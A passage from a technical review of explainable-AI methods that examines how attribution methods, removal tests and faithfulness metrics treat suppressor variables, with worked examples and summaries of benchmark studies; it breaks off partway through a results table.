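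Researchers have applied the same tests to language models, where the features are tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks the model's attention to selected tokens and reports results for both removal orders and the symmetric relevance gain. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes tests that delete or insert 5% of the tokens at a time, and records how often the predicted class flips.

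### Why the suppressor keeps its score

Suppose now that someone has found a perfect replacement for x2 in the two-feature example, with no artefacts and no unrealistic inputs. Call the replacement R. A sensible replacement shouldn't bring in new information about the label, so assume that R says nothing about y that x1 doesn't already reveal:

> P(y | x1, R) = P(y | x1)

Given x1 and R, no rule can do better than to pick the likelier label, which is right with probability max P(y | x1, R). By the assumption, this equals max P(y | x1), the success rate of the best rule that uses x1 alone. Averaged over all examples, that rule is right 86.8% of the time in the worked case. So no model can exceed 86.8% once R has taken the place of x2, whether it is the original model or a retrained one. The intact model reached 96.9%, and therefore

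> loss of accuracy ≥ 96.9 − 86.8 = 10.1 percentage points

The assumption holds for any replacement made from x1 and independent random numbers, which covers nearly all the repairs:

| Treatment of x2 | Accuracy afterwards | Suppressor's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without x2 | 86.8% | 10.1 |
| Filling with the mean | 86.8% | 10.1 |
| Linear imputation from x1 | 86.8% | 10.1 |
| Resampling x2 given x1 | 81.6% | 15.3 |
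| Shuffling x2 | 80.9% | 16.0 |

Conditional resampling is the most realistic of the fixes that keep the original model, but it is hardly better than shuffling for this purpose. Drawing a plausible x2 for a given x1 amounts to guessing the label from x1 and then drawing an x2 that fits the guess. The guess is wrong about 19% of the time, and the model usually predicts the guessed label.

The result is the same with squared error. Hooker and Mentch show that for a linear model fitted by least squares, dropping a feature and refitting gives a score equal to the feature's squared weight times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. With two features, refitting makes both scores smaller than shuffling does, by the same factor. In the worked case, shuffling gives 2.17 for x1 and 0.62 for x2, while refitting gives 0.78 and 0.22, so the suppressor gets 28% of the informative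 feature's score with either method.

The argument doesn't cover a test that averages the model's raw output, because such a test doesn't measure accuracy. With mean filling, the test still gives the suppressor a score of zero, but linear imputation, which is more realistic, produces a nonzero score. When x1 is high, the imputer fills in a high value for the noise, although the label may be what raised x1. The model then subtracts the imputed noise and removes part of the label's signal with it. As a result, average support for the correct class falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

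### What if the model is not optimal?

The 10.1 points assume that the full model is Bayes-optimal. For any other model, the same proof gives a lower bound equal to the model's accuracy minus 86.8%, the accuracy of the best x1-only rule. Every such test therefore gives the suppressor, x2, a positive score if the model beats that rule. For instance, a model that applies only half the optimal correction is right 93.9% of the time, so x2 gets at least 7.1 points.

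If a model doesn't beat that rule, the bound is no longer positive, so the score can be zero or negative. If the model ignores x2, removing x2 changes nothing and the score is zero. If the model adds x2 when it should subtract it, as in the rule x1 + x2, its accuracy is only 74.5%. Setting x2 to zero raises accuracy by about 12 points, which gives the suppressor a negative score. A score of zero or below may therefore reflect a poor model rather than a successful test.

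The proof can also fail if the mask leaks information. If an attribution marks x2 for removal in only some examples, the pattern of removals may depend on the original x2 and so reveal part of the label. A retrained model could then exceed 86.8%. This would lower the suppressor's score, but only because of the leak that ROAD is meant to prevent.

### Retraining can favour the suppressor

Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data that happen to contain suppressors. Four of the 16 features carry the label signal, and the other twelve carry only noise and a distractor that all 16 share. They ranked those twelve as most important, as the worst possible attribution would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the twelve, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative features.

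Whether retraining solves the suppressor problem depends on the data. The distractor enters each of the four informative features with a different strength, so a retrained model can combine them to cancel most of it. For typical strengths, the twelve suppressors improve accuracy by only one or two points once the model has the four informative features.

Things are different in the invented example with five instruments, where the disturbance leaks equally into all four informative readings and only x5 can cancel it. Dropping x5 and retraining costs 16.3 points of accuracy. Dropping one informative feature and retraining costs 1.9, compared with 4.4 when the weights stay fixed, because the new model makes better use of the other three. Retraining thus widens the suppressor's lead. The cumulative version, which corresponds to ROAR, gives these accuracies:

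| Number of features removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor first, then the informative features | 81.4% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 76.0% | 50% |
| Informative features first, then the suppressor | 95.8% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 50% | 50% |

Average accuracy is lower with the suppressor removed first, no matter how many features the test removes, so ROAR would give the higher score to the attribution that puts the suppressor on top. With fixed weights, the informative-first ranking did better from the third removal on, but retraining eliminates that advantage. Combining both removal orders doesn't help here, because the symmetric relevance gain computed from the retrained accuracies is positive for the ranking with the suppressor on top and negative for its reverse. The reverse ranking puts all four informative features first, yet it scores worse than a random ranking.

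### Two statistical questions

The suppressor's score makes more sense once we separate two questions that people ask about a feature. Take a doctor with several biomarkers and a disease. The doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with the disease on its own, or whether measuring it still helps once all the other biomarkers are known. In symbols, the two possibilities are

> associated alone: X_j is not independent of Y
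> helps given the rest: X_j is not independent of Y given all the other features

Only the second statement is true of a suppressor, so a test of that statement should give the suppressor a positive score. A better implementation of the test will only do so more reliably.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* shows which of these questions each common importance measure can answer. LOCO ("leave one covariate out") retrains the model without one feature. LOCI ("leave one covariate in") compares a model that has only that feature with the best constant prediction. SAGE ("Shapley additive global importance") uses value functions, which measure how well the model predicts from only a given set of features. A feature's SAGE value is the average gain from adding it to each possible set of other features. The conditional version hides the missing features by averaging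 over values that fit the given ones, while the marginal version ignores that dependence. The last column gives the suppressor's score in the worked case, in points of accuracy.

| Measure | What a nonzero score implies | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Associated alone, if the features are independent of each other given the target | 16.0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | Helps given the rest | 15.3 |
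| LOCO | Helps given the rest, for optimal models | 10.1 |
| Conditional SAGE value | Helps given at least one set of other features (possibly none), for optimal models | 5.0 |
| LOCI | Associated alone, for optimal models | 0 |
| Conditional SAGE value function, x2 only | Associated alone, for optimal models | 0 |
| Marginal SAGE value function, x2 only | Associated alone, for optimal models with independent features | 0 (−0.25 in squared error) |

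The conditional measures do correct one mistake. In a simulation in the guide, a linear model contained the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, where the two features were near-copies and unrelated to the target. Shuffling gave both a positive score, but conditional permutation and LOCO correctly singled out the one feature that helped given the rest. Unlike a suppressor, which does help, the near-copies were useless in every sense.

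*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) rejects the reading of permutation importance as a test of association alone, along with the similar reading of marginal SAGE. It argues that an optimal model does not use a feature that adds nothing to the others, so altering that feature changes nothing and it scores zero even if it is associated with the target. Both measures therefore depend first on whether the feature helps given the rest. In the guide's simulation, for example, permutation importance missed a feature that was associated with the target, apparently because the model relied on a close copy. The suppressor is the opposite case, since it has a positive score but no association with the target.

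### Starting from nothing

The scores in the table fall to zero only when the comparison begins with no features. In the two-feature example, adding x2 to x1 raises accuracy from 86.8% to 96.9%, while adding it to the empty set leaves accuracy at 50%. The SAGE value averages the two gains, so the suppressor still scores 5.0 points, half of its gain when added to x1. With more features, a suppressor may also add nothing to some other sets, such as one whose features don't contain the noise it could cancel, but its independence from the target guarantees a zero gain only for the empty set.

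Even when we start from the empty set, the result depends on how the test hides the other features. Suppose we know x2 and average the model's output over the values of x1 that tend to occur with it. The model subtracts exactly the noise we expect in x1, so the average output is zero whatever x2 is, and x2 gets no credit. If we instead average over all values of x1 regardless of x2, the output is w2·x2, a correction for noise that the averaging has removed. This adds 0.25 to the squared error and produces the negative score in the table. In practice, as *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) notes, exact conditional sampling is intractable and people usually compute SAGE by permuting values, so they get the marginal version even if they wanted the conditional one.

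LOCI avoids the sampling problem because it only requires a model with a single input, which takes little compute to train. But it hardly tests the original model any more, since neither of the models it compares needs to resemble the original. According to the guide, one could answer the question LOCI addresses without importance scores, by testing directly whether the feature and the target are independent. Such a test would also give zero to features that predict the target only in combination with others, which is one of the main objections to using it as a standard for importance.

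## Do faithfulness metrics reward attribution methods that highlight suppressors?

Most faithfulness metrics reward attributions that highlight suppressors, because they compare an attribution with the model's function, which depends on the suppressor. In a linear model, an attribution that gives the suppressor its full weight can get a perfect score on infidelity and faithfulness correlation, two widely used metrics, while one that gives it zero scores lower. Many popular attribution methods also credit the suppressor, so they agree with the metrics, although neither takes the target into account.

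### What the methods output

Wilming and colleagues derived the output of a long list of methods on the two-feature example. Briefly, the methods work as follows:

- The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. In a linear model it equals the weight.
- LIME samples points around an input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs there. If the original model is already linear, LIME recovers its weights up to a common factor.
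- Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input. The gradient of a linear model is constant, so the score is wj·(xj − x′j).
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through a network layer by layer. For a linear model with a reference point of zero, each feature receives wj·xj.
- A partial dependence plot sets one feature to a chosen value in every example, leaves the other features alone and averages the output.
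- SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders.
- A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input at which the model would change its decision.
- An M-plot, or marginal plot, averages the output over only those examples in which the feature really has the chosen value.
- FIRM, the "feature importance ranking measure", is the standard deviation of the M-plot.

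The worked example from the earlier sections uses the model f = 0.703·x1 − 0.711·x2. The table shows each method's result for the input x1 = 0.2, x2 = −0.7. The model's output for this input is 0.64, and it predicts +1. The baselines are zero, and m is the expected value of x2 given x1.

| Method | Formula for x1 | Formula for x2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | w1 | w2 | 0.70 | −0.71 |
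| Integrated gradients, LRP | w1·x1 | w2·x2 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Partial dependence, marginal SHAP | w1·x1 | w2·x2 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Conditional SHAP | w1·x1 + ½·w2·(x2 + m) | ½·w2·(x2 − m) | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Counterfactual (change needed) | −f·w1 | −f·w2 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| M-plot | w1·x1 + w2·m | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| FIRM | standard deviation of the M-plot | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |

Wilming and colleagues print a different expression for integrated gradients, with squared feature values, and their counterfactual formula gives a point that is not on the decision boundary. Neither slip changes their conclusion, because x2 appears in both the printed and the corrected formulas.

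For this input, integrated gradients, LRP, partial dependence and marginal SHAP all give the suppressor more than three times the score of the informative feature. The scores are arithmetically correct because x1 = 0.2 is weak evidence for +1 on its own, and most of the output comes from the correction for a large negative disturbance.

Counterfactuals are easy to misread in the same way. In the invented blood pressure example, a 30-year-old with a reading of 131 is 16 points above the healthy baseline. If the model's threshold is halfway between the healthy baseline and the level for ill patients, it will stop flagging the patient if the reading falls below 122.5, or if the reading stays at 131 and the patient is older than 47. The statement about age is true of the model, but a patient could easily take it to mean that the disease is less common in older people.

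### The two versions of SHAP

Like SAGE, SHAP has a marginal and a conditional rule for averaging over features not yet revealed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent. A suppressor works only if it is correlated with another feature, so the rules always disagree when the data contain a suppressor.

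Conditional SHAP takes the correlation into account but still gives x2 some attribution. If x2 comes first in the order, the expected output stays at zero, because x2 alone carries no information about the label. If x2 comes second, x1 is already known, and adding x2 moves the expected output by w2·(x2 − m). SHAP averages the two orders, so x2 receives half of that amount.

The score of x2 therefore depends on x1 through m, which is

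> m = (c·s2/s1) · (x1 − tanh(x1/s1²))

The bracket is the expected noise in x1 given its value. If x2 = 0, marginal SHAP gives x2 a score of zero, while conditional SHAP gives it 0.23 when x1 = 2 and −0.23 when x1 = −2. A high x1 suggests some positive noise, so x2 = 0 is evidence for the label +1. When x1 is low, the same x2 value is evidence against +1. Whether a suppressor's value counts for or against a class therefore depends on another feature, and a reader can't see this dependence from the scores.

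Wilming and colleagues also consider Shapley scores based on R², the share of variance that a regression explains. They split R² into one term per feature, the feature's weight times its correlation with the target. Because x2 is uncorrelated with the target, it gets no credit as long as all the terms come from one trained model. If we refit the model for each subset of features, their formula gives x2 a score of −0.11 in the worked case. But the split is valid only for least-squares weights on standardized features, and their weights have a different scale. With proper least-squares fits, adding x2 to x1 raises R² from 0.56 to 0.78, and x2 gets half of the gain, or +0.11.

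### Why M-plots and FIRM give zero

The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients, LRP, partial dependence, marginal SHAP and the counterfactual all depend on what the function does when x2 changes and x1 stays put. Conditional SHAP uses the data distribution, but it still gives x2 credit for what it adds once x1 is known. M-plots and FIRM average the output given x2 alone. As with the conditional SAGE value function, the result is zero because the optimal correction cancels the noise expected in x1:

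> E[f given x2] = w1·(c·s1/s2)·x2 + w2·x2 = 0

Wilming and colleagues explain the good behaviour of these methods by their use of the data's correlation structure. This is partly right, but the cancellation also requires the model to have the right weights. If a model ignores the suppressor, so that f = x1, the average output given x2 is 1.01·x2, because a high x2 tends to come with a high x1. FIRM then gives x2 a score of 0.72, compared with 1.34 for x1. That is more than half the score of the informative feature, even though x2 is unrelated to the target and has no effect on the model. The gradient correctly gives x2 zero. A model that applies half of the optimal correction also produces a nonzero M-plot for x2, so these methods are only guaranteed to give x2 zero when the model cancels the noise completely.

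### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed infidelity as a general measure of how well an attribution predicts the model's response to changes. Write φ for the list of scores and I for a random perturbation, which we subtract from the input x. The scores predict that the output will fall by φ·I, meaning the sum of each score times the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

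> infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Lower is better. The perturbation can take many forms, such as small Gaussian noise or the replacement of some features by a baseline.

For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the constant b cancels and the actual fall in output is

> f(x) − f(x − I) = w·x − w·(x − I) = w·I

Substituting this into the definition gives

> infidelity = E[((φ − w)·I)²]

The weight vector φ = w therefore has an infidelity of exactly zero. Yeh and colleagues' general formula for the best explanation gives the same answer, and the answer is unique as long as the perturbations vary in every direction. An attribution that keeps the correct weight for x1 but gives the suppressor zero has

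> infidelity = w2² · E[I2²]

The penalty for leaving out the suppressor, x2, is positive whenever the model uses x2 and the test perturbs it. In the worked case, if the perturbations are independent Gaussians with a fifth of each feature's standard deviation, the penalty is 0.010 for leaving out the suppressor and 0.036 for leaving out the informative feature.

The order reverses in the invented example with five instruments, where the model averages four informative readings and subtracts the disturbance recorded by the suppressor, x5. An attribution that credits only the four informative features has an infidelity of 0.040, while one that credits only the suppressor has an infidelity of 0.030. The second therefore counts as more faithful, even though it leaves out every feature that carries information about the label.

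More realistic perturbations do not help either. In the simplest version of the two-feature example, a realistic change in the disturbance moves both features by the same amount t and leaves the output x1 − x2 unchanged. The weights (1, −1) correctly predict no change, while the scores (1, 0), which someone interested in the label might want, wrongly predict a change of t.

Yeh and colleagues also prove that several existing methods minimise infidelity for particular perturbations. The gradient does so for tiny changes to one feature at a time, occlusion scores for setting one feature at a time to zero, and Shapley values for a certain distribution over groups of features. The choice of perturbation therefore determines which method scores best. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, all three methods give the suppressor either its weight or its weight times its value.

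### Faithfulness correlation

Infidelity depends on the size of the scores as well as their proportions. Faithfulness correlation depends only on the proportions. The test picks random subsets of features, replaces each subset with baseline values, and compares the fall in output with the total score of the replaced features:

> faithfulness correlation = correlation over subsets S of [sum of φj for j in S] and [f(x) − f(x with S replaced)]

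Yeh and colleagues designed infidelity as a generalisation of a measure of this kind, which they credit to Ancona and colleagues. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, replacing the features in S lowers the output by the sum of wj·xj over S. Scores of wj·xj therefore have a correlation of 1, the best possible value.

An attribution that leaves out the suppressor can score low or high, depending on the input. If each feature is included in the subset with probability one half, independently of the other, the correlation equals the cosine of the angle between the attribution and the list of products wj·xj. At x1 = 0.2 and x2 = −0.7, an attribution that credits only x1 scores 0.27. At an input where x2 is close to zero, the same attribution would score almost 1, because the model makes almost no correction.

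### Are the metrics wrong?

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation are correct as measures of what the function depends on. The output changes when x2 changes and x1 stays the same, and an attribution that gives x2 zero fails to predict that change. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, go further and use the products wj·xj of a sparse linear model as their benchmark for a faithful explanation, on the grounds that such a model's mechanism is directly visible. By that benchmark, an attribution that omits the suppressor is incomplete.

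However, an example from their study shows that such a score may imply little about predictions. They took a linear classifier of handwritten digits and changed the weights on the top left pixel so that it had the largest product for every class. This raised the scores of all ten digits by the same amount, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The pixel had the highest faithful attribution in every image but no influence on any decision, whereas a suppressor improves the predictions.

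Neither metric includes the target y. As Haufe and colleagues pointed out, the same weights can cancel a disturbance in one dataset and add up separate evidence about the target in another. With the same perturbations, any given attribution has the same infidelity in both cases. A good infidelity score therefore can't show whether the model uses x2 for its information about the target or about noise. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the right metric depends on what one takes the explanation to mean. Infidelity can test the claim that the output would change if x2 changed, but not the claim that x2 is a sign of the disease.

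### Explainers trained on the test

Some recent methods learn to produce attributions that score well on deletion and insertion, the tests that remove or add pixels in ranked order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes one called Ra-NEM. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), who wrote it, attach a second network to a fixed image classifier and train it as follows:

1. The second network scores every pixel, using the classifier's internal representations of the image.
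2. A random procedure selects the k pixels with the highest scores after adding noise, where k is itself random, and fills in the rest with black, a blurred copy or random values.
3. The classifier processes the result, and training adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

They then measured the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494. The next best method averaged 0.455, though over only three of the classifiers. Ra-NEM came fifth on one classifier, VGG16, even though it optimises this measure.

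AHA, the method in *Learn to Rank*, replaces the sorting of pixels with a smooth approximation, so that training can follow the gradient of the deletion and insertion scores directly. With a vision transformer as the classifier, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.473. Three further training steps on each test image, using the same objective, raised this to 0.527, compared with 0.496 for TIS, the best competing method. TIS still did better on a measure that AHA does not optimise, the average loss of confidence when the attribution map is used to dim the image, with a loss of 11.2% against 12.5% for AHA after the extra steps.

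Training a method on a measure is fine if one accepts the measure as a definition of importance, a condition the title of the Ra-NEM paper makes explicit. The method's score on that measure then shows that the training worked, but it is no longer independent evidence that the attribution is right. *Learn to Rank* acknowledges that deletion and insertion are proxies, and reports additional tests to rule out artefacts of the objective. Two of these, ROAD and a check of how well the maps fit object outlines, use procedures other than deletion and insertion. Only the outlines provide information from outside the classifier, and they would expose a suppressor only if it lay outside the object.

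In other checks, Møller and colleagues found that their attributions changed little when they added small disturbances to the input, and changed a lot when they randomised the classifier's weights. Both properties are useful, but the gradient of a linear model has them too, because it is the same for every input and changes with the weights. That gradient still credits the suppressor in full.

A perfectly trained explainer would rank features in the order that scores best on both deletion and insertion. For a linear model with missing features set to zero, this order can be calculated exactly. It runs from the largest to the smallest contribution to the predicted class, where feature j contributes wj·xj if the prediction is +1 and −wj·xj if it is −1. Removing or inserting features in this order lowers the deletion curve and raises the insertion curve as much as possible at every step. In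 the worked case, this ranking puts the suppressor first in about 25% of examples.

With the five instruments, the suppressor ranks first in about 34% of examples, and each informative feature ranks first in about 16%. The suppressor ranks last in about half, when the noise correction works against the predicted class. In the earlier cumulative test on the same model, a fixed order with the suppressor last scored better if the test ran to the end. An explainer that ranks features separately for each input can score better than any fixed order by moving the suppressor to the top whenever the noise correction supports the prediction.

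### Which metrics notice a damaged explanation?

The objections so far concern metrics that work as their designers intended. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tested whether metrics do work as intended. The study covers 13 real tabular datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four kinds of model: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. It explains the models with partial dependence, SHAP, LIME and accumulated local effects, a relative of partial dependence that avoids unrealistic combinations of features.

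They also propose a metric that turns an explanation into one curve per feature, adds up the curves, and measures how much of the variance in the model's predictions on new data the sum reproduces. The basic version fits only an overall constant, so a good result must come from the explanation.

To test the metrics, they deliberately damaged explanations of models trained on the 13 real datasets. They either added noise to each curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's spread, or shuffled the curve's values, which preserved each feature's range of effects but matched them to the wrong feature values. The table shows how often each metric gave the intact explanation the better score. Guessing would give 50%.

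| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
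| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

The damaged explanation usually scored better on sparseness and complexity. Both measure how concentrated an attribution is on a few features, and noise can increase concentration by inflating one feature's attribution at random. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, did well because damage makes the curves jagged. But Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant attribution gets a perfect score on it despite explaining nothing.

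The derivation above makes infidelity's failure on shuffled curves more surprising. Selbæk and Hammer explain that shuffling preserves the sizes of the scores, and that infidelity is largely a test of size. This would account for a result near 50%, but not for one well below it. One possible reason is that linear interpolation between shuffled values averages high and low points, which makes the shuffled scores smaller. Another possible reason is a mismatch of units. Infidelity multiplies scores by changes in the features, so the scores should be slopes such as wj, but SHAP gives contributions such as wj·xj. Yeh and colleagues warn that these two kinds of scores need to be compared separately.

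Selbæk and Hammer also caution that the test may favor their metric, because they damaged the curves rather than the original scores and the metric is built from curves. They do not claim that it beats faithfulness correlation, and the difference between the two is not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that faithfulness correlation can detect a broken explanation. It doesn't show whether the intact explanation should include suppressors, because the test treats the intact version as correct and would count an attribution that removes the suppressor as damaged. In the worked case, adding the two partial dependence curves reproduces the model exactly and scores 1. Dropping the suppressor's curve lowers the score to 0.60, and replacing both curves with M-plots gives 0.74.

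A control in the study amounts to the same comparison on real data. To check that the curve-building step did not explain their results, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's own predictions within narrow ranges of each feature, which produces an M-plot. They then used a regression to rescale the curves, because each M-plot also includes the effects of correlated features. M-plots, which give an ideal suppressor zero, reproduced 78.1% of the variance in the predictions, compared with 80.5% for partial dependence and 82.3% for SHAP, which both give it credit. The study did not look for suppressors, so they may have had nothing to do with the gap.

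### Features inside a language model

Researchers also apply attribution methods to features that a model computes internally. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with a sparse autoencoder. This second network re-expresses the model's internal activity at one layer as 32,768 features, few of which are active at once.

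They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's importance to a probe. To check the scores, they set a feature to zero (ablation) or added a fixed amount to it (steering) in the language model, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

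For a neural-network probe, the attribution methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They agreed less well with the interventions. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered 116 features, SHAP's correlation with the size of the effect was 0.28, and with its direction −0.16, which is not distinguishable from zero. Of 15 such correlations across the neural-network and linear probes, six remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Three of those six are the same result, because the three attribution methods give identical scores for a linear probe.

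The earlier reasoning about suppressors also applies to this kind of check. Imagine a feature that responds to horror films, which are as likely to get good reviews as bad ones. Another feature responds to gloomy words, which are more common in bad reviews and in descriptions of horror films. A probe can subtract the horror feature from the gloomy one, and SHAP will assign importance to both. If the language model makes a similar correction, steering the horror feature will change the words the model chooses. Both SHAP and the intervention will then identify the horror feature as important, although it carries no information about whether the review is positive.

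Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions test the language model. The probe may cancel noise that the language model doesn't, or vice versa. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this setup to find out whether the scores also hold for the language model, but it means a low correlation need not be due to a flaw in SHAP.

One of their experiments comes closer to testing for information about sentiment. They made pairs of sentences that differed only in a sentiment word or clause, and tested whether the features with high attribution scores were the ones whose activity had changed. A feature that doesn't depend on sentiment should not change, so giving a pure suppressor a high score would count as a mistake. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time when the edit added a clause with a clear sentiment, but only 52%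 of the time, barely better than chance, when the edit deleted a sentiment word.

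## How do attribution methods perform when the informative features are known?

Popular attribution methods are poor at picking out the informative features when the data contain suppressors. In a benchmark with linear models, permutation importance and LIME scored an informative pixel above an uninformative one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores based on each feature's covariance with the model's output were almost perfect, but the benchmark's definition of a correct answer favours them. Attribution methods also made many errors in later benchmarks with neural networks, though some of these errors were unrelated to suppressors.

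### Why the data are artificial

With real data, researchers can test whether each feature is associated with the target, but these tests are error-prone when the sample is small or the relation is complicated. Experts can mark the important features instead, but they also make mistakes. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, point out that a doctor may overlook a real sign of disease that a model has found, or may mistakenly mark a confounder or even a suppressor. Scoring an attribution method against the doctor's marks could then penalize it for a correct attribution.

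Researchers can instead generate data, or alter real data, so that they control which features are informative about the label. Haufe and colleagues recommend this when a mathematical proof of how a method behaves is infeasible or wouldn't show whether the method is useful.

### A linear benchmark with 64 pixels

In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues enlarge the two-feature example to images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image is a weighted sum of a signal, a distractor and noise:

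> x = λ1·a·y + λ2·d·ρ + λ3·η

As before, y is the label. The distractor's strength, ρ, is a random number unrelated to y. The fixed patterns a and d determine which pixels the signal and the distractor affect. The signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor appears in the upper left and upper right. A model can therefore use the upper right corner, which contains no signal, to remove the distractor from the upper left.

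The noise η covers the whole image, with random correlations between pixels, so even pixels in the lower right corner, which contain neither signal nor distractor, can act as weak suppressors.

Wilming and colleagues scaled the three parts to the same overall size and set the signal's weight, λ1, to 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08. The distractor and the noise shared the remaining weight equally, so the strongest signal was only about a sixth the size of the distractor. For each setting, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, trained linear classifiers on 800 images and kept 200 for validation. Some attribution methods work only on neural networks, so the researchers trained both a logistic regression and an equivalent single-layer network. Validation accuracy was 50% with no signal and close to 100% at λ1 = 0.08.

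They used two measures to compare the size of each pixel's score with the true set of informative pixels:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random informative pixel gets a higher score than a random uninformative one. Guessing gives 0.5.
- PREC90 applies a cut-off that excludes at least 90% of the uninformative pixels, and gives the share of informative pixels among those that remain. It is lenient towards a method that leaves out some informative pixels, since the model may not use them all.

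The comparison included methods that earlier sections did not cover. PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the activation pattern (the covariance of each feature with the model's output) to the layers of a neural network. Deep Taylor decomposition is related to LRP. Anchors searches for a small set of features that keeps the prediction stable when the others change. Permutation importance came in two versions, one based on the error rate and the other on the loss.

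| Method | AUROC with a strong signal | Importance in the upper right corner |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Close to 1 | Little or none |
| Correlation with the output | Somewhat lower, more variable | Little or none |
| SHAP | Moderate | Substantial |
| LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate | About as much as the upper left |
| LIME | About 0.6 | About as much as the upper left |
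| Permutation importance (both versions) | About 0.6 | About as much as the upper left |
| Anchors | Low | About as much as the upper left |

The study gives numerical results only for LIME and the two permutation methods and shows the other results in plots. The last column describes heat maps from a single dataset.

Permutation importance even gave the upper right corner, which has no signal, more importance than the lower left, which has signal without the distractor. The suppressor also ranked first in the invented example with five instruments. However, suppressors only partly explain the low AUROC. Permutation importance highlighted only a few pixels and left most others near zero, which lowers AUROC even if the highlighted pixels are the right ones. The gap to other methods was smaller on PREC90, although the methods ranked in a similar order.

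SHAP's middling result is consistent with the earlier calculation. Wilming and colleagues used conditional SHAP, which gave the suppressor only partial credit in the two-feature example.

The results for single images are harder to explain by suppressors alone. The gradient ranked just below PatternNet and PatternAttribution and above LRP, although both the gradient and LRP assign importance to suppressors. LRP likely did worse than the gradient because it multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, which is mostly noise in any one image.

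### Why the activation pattern wins

The success of the activation pattern follows almost directly from the way the benchmark defines a right answer. Write Σ for the matrix of covariances between the features. The least-squares weights of a linear model are

> w = Σ⁻¹ · Cov(x, y)

so the covariance of the features with the model's output is

> Cov(x, w·x) = Σ·w = Cov(x, y)

In this benchmark, the informative pixels are exactly those that covary with the label, so the activation pattern of a well-fitted model matches the ground truth apart from sampling error. Logistic regression finds nearly the same weights, up to scale, on such data, and in the experiment 800 training images were enough for the argument to hold in practice. The experiment can't show whether this also holds for nonlinear models.

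A second experiment removed the signal from the lower left corner. The only remaining informative pixels were the eight in the upper left, all covered by the distractor, so the classifier depended more on the suppressors. PREC90 fell markedly for the methods that assign importance to suppressors. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because informative pixels now made up only 12.5% of the image, which gave any method more chances to make mistakes.

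### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to neural networks and nonlinear tasks. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels and contain one or both of two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes known from Tetris. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a faint T near the top left means one class and a faint L near the bottom right means the other.
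- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes in the same places, but each shape scales the background instead of adding to it.
- In the rigid task, the shapes appear at random positions and in random rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

The background is uncorrelated noise, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels have similar values, or a photograph from ImageNet. Suppressors arise with smoothed noise because a pixel just outside a shape has nearly the same noise as a pixel just inside it.

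Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network on datasets of 40,000 images. They used the linear classifier only for the linear task. They chose the signal strength separately for each task and background, aiming for an average accuracy of at least 80%. The table gives the results for the fully connected network.

| Task | Signal, uncorrelated noise | Accuracy | Signal, correlated noise | Accuracy |
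|---|---|---|---|---|
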